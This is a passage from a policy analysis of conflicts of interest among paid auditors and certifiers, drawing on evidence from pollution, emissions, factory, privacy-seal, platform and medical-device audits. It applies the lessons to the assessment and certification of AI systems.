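"The Credit Ratings Game" predicts that agencies will inflate ratings more for large issuers and repeat customers. It also predicts more inflated ratings during booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose an agency. AI companies are in a boom now, and a purchasing officer who only checks for a certificate behaves much like a trusting investor.

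### Renewals, consulting and future jobs

An assessor that refuses a certificate may lose the client's fees for good. Honesty then pays if the chance of exposure is at least the client's share of the assessor's profit, divided by *δ*. If exposure takes several years, the assessor keeps earning until then, so the chance of exposure must be higher for honesty to pay. The table again assumes that *δ* is 0.9.

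| Client's share of the assessor's profit | Chance of exposure needed if it comes after one year | Chance needed if it comes after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 15% | 17% | 25% |
| 25% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 56% | 85% |
| 100% | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

An assessor with only one client has no financial reason to protect its reputation by refusing that client a certificate, because it would have no income left to protect after the refusal.

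Even a large firm may be lenient. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviewed research on whether big accounting firms resist pressure better than small ones and found the evidence inconclusive. A client that provides 1% of a firm's income may provide most of one partner's work, and that partner's career depends on keeping the client. The partner may also plan to retire or move before anyone discovers a fault.

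Some auditors offer a cheap first audit, hoping for more profitable work later, a practice called low-balling. An assessor that lost money on the first audit needs to keep the client to recover the loss. Some studies suggest that low-balling makes auditors more willing to give way to clients, but Moore and colleagues also cite work that suggests the opposite.

An assessor may be lenient in the hope of winning later work from the client, such as consulting. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profit. Researchers still disagree about whether this income biased the firms' audits.

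In theory, consulting can push an assessor toward leniency or toward honesty. The assessor described earlier earns $1 million a year and would gain $500,000 by passing a bad client. If that client also offers a consulting contract worth $1 million, the gain rises to $1.5 million, and the chance of exposure needed to keep the assessor honest rises from 5.6% to about 17%. But if the assessor does consulting for all its clients, and this triples both the gain and its yearly profit, the required chance stays at 5.6%. Strausz was describing this second effect when he warned that banning auditors from consulting could make capture worse, because an honest auditor would have less future income to protect. His warning is weakest where one client supplies most of the consulting work.

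An assessor's staff can have personal reasons to be lenient. Someone who hopes to work for a client has an incentive to avoid offending its managers, even if her employer is willing to lose the contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI also hold shares in the companies they might assess. Many of these companies are not publicly traded, so former employees can't easily sell their shares at short notice. A staff member with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if her report lowered their value by 5%.

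### Bias that the assessor doesn't notice

In all these calculations, leniency is a decision, but Moore and colleagues argue that most auditors never decide to mislead anyone. They look harder for evidence that supports the conclusion they want and examine unwelcome evidence more critically, while believing they are being fair.

Small concessions can then build on each other. In the first year, an auditor accepts a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second year, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would raise the question of why she accepted the first step. By the fourth year, she may be helping to hide the problem. At each point, honesty would bring her certain and immediate harm, while the penalty for going along is uncertain and distant. People who face that choice tend to risk the later penalty.

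*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested part of this theory on 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. The auditors judged five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

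The difference is modest, and the cases were hypothetical. The auditors were probably also on their guard, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and had signed a consent form with "bias" in its title.

In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups thought their roles had shifted their estimates by less than $1 million on average.

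These private estimates didn't differ significantly whether the advisers received a flat fee, a payment tied to the deal or the prospect of future business. A flat audit fee may therefore not remove all of the bias. But the effect on assessors could be smaller, because the advisers had openly taken one side and assessors aren't supposed to.

The 2010 experiment did not support another part of the theory, the 2006 article's suggestion that people accept someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. The auditors were no stricter when they had to work out their own answer before they saw the company's. Such a tendency would matter in AI, where assessors often review a safety case that the developer has written.

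AI assessors have no agreed pass mark for most dangerous capabilities, which leaves plenty of room for unconscious bias. An assessor deciding whether a worrying result was a fluke can reach the client's preferred answer without breaking any rule.

### When the client is a frontier developer

Frontier developers are few and very large, so it is hard for an assessor to avoid depending heavily on any one of them for income. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. An assessor with five equal clients would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors could meet limits that low, and suggest a higher one may be necessary.

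Many assessors are also small. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* gives this as a reason they can become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research, a non-profit known for testing whether models deceive people, had about 15 to 20 staff at the start of 2026. If an organisation that size cost $4 million a year to run, one $1 million audit would cover a quarter of its budget. Evaluators that take no fees, such as METR, still depend on developers for access.

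The chance of exposure may be low as well. Suppose an assessor wrongly approves a developer's safeguards, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that this leads to a visible accident. Suppose also that investigators trace half of such accidents to the safeguards, and that the public blames the assessor in half of those cases. The chance of exposure is then 5%. If exposure comes after a year, the assessor does better by approving any client that provides more than 4.5% of the assessor's profit.

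Delay makes leniency more attractive. A developer may replace its model within months, so when a failure appears, the assessor can argue that it examined an earlier version. If exposure takes five years, an assessor with four equal clients needs to expect a 42% chance of exposure for strictness to be in its financial interest. It would also lose its reputation only after the accident, and it can lose no more than its own business, however great the damage.

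A serious counterargument is that, in Strausz's terms, a small group of well-paid assessors under constant observation could be more honest than a large group of cheap ones. There are so few frontier audits that many people can study each one. Rival developers, journalists and academic researchers all have reasons to look for mistakes, and millions of users try the models after release. Some governments can also run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, none of which depends on audit fees.

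Public attention can also tempt assessors to be lenient. A bad report on a famous developer makes headlines, so the developer has more to gain from a mild one. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of a media backlash could lead assessors to soften critical conclusions.

Outsiders can also check only some of an assessor's work. Thousands of people can test within days whether a public model refuses to write attack code, but they can't see how well its developer guards the model weights.

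## Evidence on assessors paid by those they assess

Researchers must compare an assessor's reported result with the true one to measure its leniency, but they rarely know the true result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists learned it by sending a second team to repeat measurements that paid auditors had made.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme that economists studied, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. Its staff were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in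 a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports.

Audit prices were so low that many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, which suggested that the safeguards were failing. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then around $480) on average, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost an estimated 40,000. Auditors and factories said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

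In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old audit system. For the other, the researchers changed how auditors got their work and pay, and added back-checks, in which someone else repeats the auditor's measurements.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
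|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | Only at the end of the second year, without the auditors' knowledge | A random 20% of readings, with the auditors' knowledge |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

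Engineering colleges did the back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges did not audit plants of this class, so they had no clients among the plants to please.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. This clustering is suspicious because a reading just under the limit lets a plant pass without looking too good to be true. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

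Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the result can't be due to the new system attracting firms that were already more honest. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

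Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The difference in averages also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the economists capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

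Because the experiment made all the changes at once, it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another, since auditors could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

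Some AI tests would allow the same kind of check. A second tester could attack the same version of a refund agent ten days later and compare the failure rates. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit produces no measurement to repeat, though another auditor could check a new sample of files. Frontier AI has too few clients for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the first year, enough to distinguish bias from chance.

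### Emissions tests in New York

In New York State, drivers choose which licensed garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the fee, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. Most garages also do repairs, which bring in far more. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car.

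*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, each extra rival led a garage to pass roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect.

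Garages cluster in cities, where cars may differ, so the researchers looked for signs that competition was the cause. They controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and made three further comparisons:

- **Fleet garages.** Some sites tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Nearby garages did not raise their pass rates.
- **Older cars.** A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes in a car's computer, but the computer then shows for a while that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Competition raised pass rates for older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones.
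- **Luxury cars.** Their owners were less likely to switch garages, and competition did not noticeably raise their pass rates.

The researchers never saw a mechanic cheat, but it is hard to think of an honest explanation that fits all three results.

Competition from nearby garages probably accounts for only a small part of the cheating, since a garage with no rival within two blocks still wants its customers to come back. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, although much of that work concerned an older test that was easier to manipulate.

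Business AI certification has a similar structure to emissions testing, with many assessors, clients who return for surveillance visits, and other services to sell. Garages in their first year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did, which could matter in a market where most assessors are new. But AI assessors can also compete on price, and some of their clients, unlike most drivers getting an emissions test, want to know about faults before a customer finds them.

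### Factory audits

Large brands commission audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. The brand pays for some audits and the supplier or its agent pays for others, so researchers can compare the two. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing firm carried out at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

The auditors reported 6.5 violations per audit on average. They reported about 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. These figures come from comparing audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, can't explain them. Who paid was not randomly assigned. The brands usually decided, and the researchers' interviews suggested that this decision did not depend on a factory's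 record. The study had no back-checks, so it can't show how many violations the auditors missed.

The effect of payment is much smaller than the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands requested these audits even when the supplier paid, so an auditing firm that hid problems risked losing the brand's business.

Who paid was one of several influences on how many violations auditors reported. Each additional training course taken by the best-trained auditor on a team was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so four or five extra courses were associated with about as large a difference as who paid. Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. Buyers of AI systems who worry about an assessor's independence therefore have reason to ask about its training too.

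An assessor can perform well on average and still miss the most serious failure. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. An assessor of AI systems could likewise report many small faults and miss the one that causes a disaster.

### Privacy seals on websites

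In the early 2000s, websites displayed seals from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine to persuade visitors that they could safely hand over personal information. Both organisations charged the sites they certified, up to about $8,000 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, while BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

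*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up at websites with single-use email addresses and counted the messages that followed. The software also downloaded programs from the sites and scanned them for spyware.

| Sites | Number in the comparison | Share that SiteAdvisor's tests found untrustworthy |
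|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy sites have the most to gain from a seal and apply for one if it is easy to get. The difference remained when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. BBBOnLine's better result could be due to chance, because it is based on three untrustworthy sites.

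TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts may be accurate, because TRUSTe's standard did not cover some of the behaviour that visitors cared about. For example, its rules did not limit how much email a site could send, so a site could correct its privacy policy, earn the seal and then email its users as much advertising as it liked.

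The data have weaknesses, since Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and the main result depends on 50 untrustworthy sites. Among all 1,554 TRUSTe members in January 2006, including less popular sites, the untrustworthy share was 3.4%, closer to the figure for uncertified sites. The share had risen from zero among the 28 members in January 1998, but Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour.

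The two seals show that assessors with the same source of income can differ in strictness, and that strictness may not be profitable. BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy seals before closing the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. An AI company with a weak product has the same reason to seek an easy certificate as those websites had, but its business customers, unlike most visitors to a website, can ask to see the report behind the certificate.

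### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies are the usual cautionary example in debates about paid assessors, and the evidence includes more than the failure of highly rated investments. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study in which Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, investments that pool many loans or bonds. The agency's surveillance team, which monitored ratings, judged these investments more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information in-house than its ratings reflected.

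Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. This comparison alone doesn't establish which agency was right, but if the agencies differed only in method, the gap would not obviously grow with the money involved.

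More competition did not help. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market, which agrees with the models in which competition weakens an assessor's reason to stay honest. Duflo and colleagues think that concentrated markets give assessors better incentives, but they conclude from recent American history that these incentives are not enough without regulatory oversight.

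Credit ratings resemble frontier AI audits in that a few large clients bring in much of the income and the products being assessed are new and complex. But a default is easier to recognise than most AI failures, so investors eventually learned which ratings had been wrong.

### Safety certificates that did carry information

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required companies to set up procedures but did not limit the number of accidents they could have. Researchers have compared certification with actual injuries.

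Certified workplaces can be safer for two reasons. Safe workplaces may be more likely to seek the certificate (selection), or the work of earning and keeping it may make them safer. Selection is enough for a buyer choosing a supplier, because the certificate still identifies safer firms, but a government that wants fewer injuries needs certification to make workplaces safer.

In the United States, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared their changes over time. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases serious enough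 to require a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. An earlier study of 211 listed American manufacturers, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), also found that safety improved after certification.

Danish evidence supports only selection with any confidence, meaning that safer workplaces are more likely to become certified. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones. The certified workplaces already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification. Three years after certification their risk was 15% lower, so the gap had barely changed. Some workplaces may have improved earlier, while preparing for the certificate, and the study can't separate that from selection.

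The American and Danish studies counted different kinds of harm in different countries, which may explain part of their disagreement. American employers also report their own injuries, so certification could have changed the reporting of injuries as well as the injuries themselves. In Spain, OHSAS 18001 certificates were more common in industries with worse accident records, so selection does not always favour safe firms.

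In 2010, Levine and Toffel compared companies certified to the quality standard ISO 9001 with uncertified ones in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian firms. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. They became slightly more likely to report no injuries, but their injury costs did not measurably change. Their faster growth doesn't show that their products got better, since a certificate can itself win contracts.

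These results are the most encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, because the two standards work similarly and clients pay the certifiers for both. They suggest that an AI certificate might identify careful companies even if auditors never test the product. But employers already have a reason to prevent injuries, because they lose money and working time when workers are hurt. An AI company may lose nothing when its software wrongly rejects a job applicant, so a similar management system could do less good.

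### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire and pay an independent auditor, at least once a year, to check whether they meet their duties under the Act, such as explaining their moderation decisions and reducing risks to the public. The platforms publish the auditors' reports. If auditors always approved the clients who paid them, these reports should be favourable.

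In the first round of Digital Services Act audits, in 2024, 18 of the 19 platforms received a negative overall result, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Wikipedia was the exception. The second round covered 23 platforms, and 21 had published reports by early December 2025. Of those 21, 19 received negative opinions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments.

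The platforms did better on most duties than their overall results suggest, because failing one duty can be enough for a negative opinion. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 duties in the first round of audits, though not all apply to every platform. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one.

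KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) gives the more detailed picture:

| Auditors' opinions | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The improvement could mean that platforms followed the law more closely, that auditors became easier to satisfy, or both. Without back-checks, nobody can tell which from these percentages.

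Critics doubt that the auditors examined the most important matters closely enough. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found unjustified gaps in what the auditors covered. The auditors also seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in any depth, especially those from recommender systems, the software that decides what users see. According to some audit reports, the platform itself had defined the benchmark for compliance. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the reports on the first 19 platforms and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

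An auditor can therefore issue a negative opinion and still be lenient. It might fault a platform for a late transparency report but accept the platform's own account of how its recommender system affects teenagers. The number of adverse findings shows that paid auditors will criticise their clients in public, but not that they found the worst problems.

Platforms can also change auditors. After the first round of audits, X hired a new firm, BDO, when it should have been working towards its first auditor's recommendations, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X still did not get a favourable overall opinion in the second round, when only Stripchat and Snapchat received one.

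Frontier AI audits would resemble these more than they resemble Gujarat's pollution audits. The clients are a few very large technology companies, the assessors include large professional firms, and the most important risks have no agreed measure. The record so far suggests that such auditors would report many breaches of clear duties, but it gives less reason to expect them to judge rigorously whether a developer's models are too dangerous.

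### Why some paid assessors were stricter than others

Clients paid their assessors in almost all of these cases, so payment alone can't explain why some assessors were much more lenient than others. The difficulty of measuring the outcome can't explain it either, because auditors and garages reported false results even for smoke and exhaust gases, which are easier to measure than the risks of an AI model.

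The chance that somebody would repeat the measurement seems to have mattered more. Under Gujarat's new system, auditors knew that the colleges would check a fifth of their readings. In 2010 New York's authorities made nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But garages carried out about seven million tests a year, roughly a thousand for every inspection, so a mechanic who passed one bad car ran little risk of being punished.

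Sending the report to someone other than the client helps only if that person uses it. Gujarat's regulator received every audit under the old system but considered them so unreliable that it gave them little more than a formal review. The brands that commissioned factory audits had their own reputations at stake and could take their business elsewhere. Platform audits are public, so researchers can compare auditors and criticise the weak ones, whereas visitors to a TRUSTe site saw only a seal.

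Assessors may also be stricter when clients have less to lose by failing. A platform that receives a negative opinion can keep operating while it deals with the auditor's findings. A New York driver whose car failed had to pay for repairs or look for another garage, and a factory in Gujarat could lose its electricity. The cases differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right. If it is, laws that make an AI certificate a condition of sale or a defence in court would increase the pressure on assessors to pass clients when the public most needs them to be strict.

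The cases studied are also unrepresentative of paid assessors. Researchers tend to study markets that already look suspicious, and in Gujarat the regulator, auditors and factories all agreed before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. The share of bad cases in the literature is therefore weak evidence of how many AI assessors will be lenient.

No published study has yet linked AI certificates to later harm. The certificates are too new to have a long record, and researchers have nothing like the injury registers that made the workplace studies possible. The published results of New York City's hiring audits give selection rates, but not what happened to the people the software rejected.

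## Who supervises the certifiers

Auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once they knew that engineering colleges would repeat some of their measurements. Nobody routinely repeats the audits behind an AI certificate, but certifiers do have supervisors. Accreditors oversee the certifiers that issue ISO certificates, and European governments oversee those that do checks under the AI Act. The accounting profession polices its own members who sign SOC 2 reports.

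### Accreditors and their rules

An accreditor examines a certifier much as the certifier examines a client. The accreditor's assessors read the certifier's procedures, check its auditors' qualifications, go through a sample of client files and sit in on some audits. They judge certifiers of management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and certifiers of products and services against ISO/IEC 17065.

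ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that the client's fee is a potential threat to impartiality. It lets certifiers take the fee but requires them to identify and control such threats. The auditors who did the work can't also decide whether to grant the certificate. The strictest rule is that neither a certifier nor any company it controls may help a client set up or run its management system. If a firm with some other tie to the certifier has advised the client, the recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying that client. The same interval applies to an auditor who used to consult for the client. The standard permits general training, so a certifier may teach Larkfield's managers what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but it may not write Larkfield's risk policy.

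ISO/IEC 17065 similarly bars a product certifier from designing, making or selling what it certifies, and from acting as a consultant to its clients. The standard also requires a safeguard, usually a committee of people with different interests, that can go to the accreditor if managers ignore its advice on impartiality. An accreditor applying this standard would probably have objected when AIUC helped its smallest client fix the problems that AIUC's own tests had found. But AIUC certifies on its own authority, so no accreditor had to decide whether this was allowed.

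These rules stop certifiers from judging their own work, but they do much less about certifiers' fear of losing a client. ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't limit the share of a certifier's income that may come from one company, or require clients to change certifiers after a few years.

Software has also made the ban on advice harder to apply. In August 2026 the American accreditor IAS accredited Thoropass to certify companies to the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 (IAS, 2026). Thoropass also sells software that helps companies prepare for audits. Blank templates resemble general training, while a program that tells a specific company which controls to adopt is closer to consultancy. Accreditors will have to make that distinction often if more software vendors become certifiers.

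ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It covers what their auditors need to know about AI and how to calculate how long an audit should take. The rules on audit time make it harder for a certifier to win clients by offering a two-day audit when a careful one would take six days. ANAB, the accreditor that oversees Schellman and Sensiba, accredited its first AI certifier ten months before the standard was published.

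### What an accreditor can do to a bad certifier

Certifiers pay their accreditor application fees, yearly fees and charges for assessors' time, so accreditors, like certifiers, depend on money from the organisations they judge. The conflict of interest is milder for accreditors. An accreditor with a hundred certifiers loses little income if it expels one, and its accreditation carries weight abroad only while other countries' accreditors recognise it. Accreditors from different countries also examine each other's work.

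EU law allows each member state only one national accreditor and bars these accreditors from competing with one another. The United States has several. ANAB and IAS both accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 27001, so a certifier that finds one too demanding can apply to the other, just as a client can choose among certifiers.

An accreditor's main sanctions are to narrow, suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation. A certifier without accreditation can still issue certificates, but customers who check will see that the certificates are no longer accredited. ANAB publishes its suspensions with a one-word reason. For example, it suspended ABS QE's accreditation for energy-management certificates from October 2025 to January 2026 and gave the reason as "Voluntary". Another certifier lost its accreditation after a suspension in 2022 that ANAB labelled "Financial". ANAB lists five certifiers as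 leaving between February and July 2026, including an Ernst & Young company. All five left voluntarily, two of them because of an acquisition.

Such records can't show how strict ANAB is. A certifier that expects a bad finding may resign first, and the entry would still read "Voluntary". Few expulsions could also mean that an accreditor had trained its certifiers well. Outsiders have more say before accreditation than after it, because ANAB publishes applicants' names and promises to consider comments that arrive within 30 days.

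An accreditor can do little about organisations that aren't its members except warn the public. IAS's *False Claims of Accreditation* lists organisations that misuse its mark. One kept using the mark while suspended, and IAS had cancelled another's accreditation in January 2026.

Accreditors can also miss sham audits because they read so few files. Suppose a certifier does 1,000 audits a year and 50 of them are shams. An accreditor that picks five files at random has a 23% chance of picking at least one sham, and would then still have to recognise it. Sitting in on audits doesn't help much, because auditors who know an assessor is watching will presumably do the work properly.

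### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, each member state names a government authority, called the notifying authority, to supervise the assessors, called notified bodies. The authority may not sell assessments or advice. It examines applicants, designates those that qualify and reports them to the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it relied on other documents.

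A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the AI system. It must not have helped design the system or advised on it. It must also carry liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability for its work.

The Act has rules against shopping for lenient assessors. A company applying for an assessment has to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies also have to tell each other which approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. If Larkfield failed with one notified body and went to a second, the second would know about the failure. Voluntary certification has no comparable rules.

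The company usually chooses and pays the assessor. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead. A notifying authority has to investigate if it suspects that a notified body no longer meets the requirements, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw that body's designation. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw a designation if the member state fails to act.

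No notified bodies for AI existed when the rules on designating them took effect on 2 August 2025. Later designations appear in NANDO, the Commission's public database. Certifiers have had little commercial reason to seek designation quickly, since lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems and most companies may check their own systems.

Stricter supervision can leave too few assessors, as happened with medical devices in the EU. In a 2017 regulation, the EU tightened its requirements for notified bodies, the organizations that assess devices, largely because of a scandal over breast implants. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified. In 2023, lawmakers gave manufacturers several more years to get new certificates, partly because there were too few assessors.

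### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. European law required an outside assessor, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which first certified PIP's quality system in 1997. PIP had declared that it used an approved medical gel, but it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

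The medical-devices directive of the time required TÜV Rheinland to audit PIP's quality system, examine the implants' design documents and inspect the company periodically. It allowed unannounced visits but did not expressly require them. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Before the inspectors came, PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial silicone.

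The fraud came to light in March 2010, when the French regulator inspected the factory after reports that unusually many implants were rupturing. By then, at least 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013. Whether TÜV Rheinland should pay damages took much longer to decide:

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
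| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable to women who had received implants |
| July 2015 | Court of Appeal, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable, because it had met its obligations |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but a duty to act on signs of a problem |
| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Not liable to one German patient, because it had no such signs |
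| October 2018 | French Court of Cassation | Overturned the 2015 ruling |
| February 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice | An assessor can in principle be liable to patients, so a lower court had to reconsider a health insurer's claim |
| May 2021 | Court of Appeal, Paris | Negligent |

The EU Court decided what the directive required of an assessor but left the conditions for damages to national law, so the same company could win in one country and lose in another. The judges disagreed mainly about what should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. PIP's purchase records would have shown that it had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was selling. Whether TÜV Rheinland had missed a warning sign depended on whether a careful audit should have included reading those records.

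PIP's fraud deceived TÜV Rheinland and would have fooled many honest auditors. But an assessment that relies on the client's honesty offers little protection against fraud. The 2017 regulation now requires unannounced audits of device makers at least once every five years. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires periodic audits and lets the notified body run extra tests, but its assessment procedure does not mention unannounced visits.

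An AI developer could deceive an assessor in a similar way, by documenting one set of training data and using another. The equivalent of PIP's purchase records might be the developer's bills for computing power. If the bills were much higher than the cost of the declared training runs, the assessor would have reason to ask what else the developer had trained.

### What liability adds

An assessor that could owe damages has more to lose than one that risks only its future business. The assessor in the earlier example had future profits worth $9 million and could gain $500,000 by passing a bad client, so the chance of exposure had to be at least 5.6% to keep it honest. If exposure also meant paying $20 million in damages a year later, worth $18 million today, a chance of about 1.9% would be enough.

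The effect is weaker if the assessor has little money or if insurance pays. It also depends on who can sue. American courts have long worried that accountants could face unlimited claims from strangers, and New York generally lets outsiders sue for negligence only if they had a close connection to the accountant. A California court took a broader view of product seals in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969). The publisher of Good Housekeeping had let a shoe seller use its seal, and the court allowed a woman who had slipped in her new shoes to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation.

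Liability also has drawbacks. An assessor that might have to pay for every accident will charge more, refuse risky clients or qualify its conclusions so heavily that buyers learn little from them.

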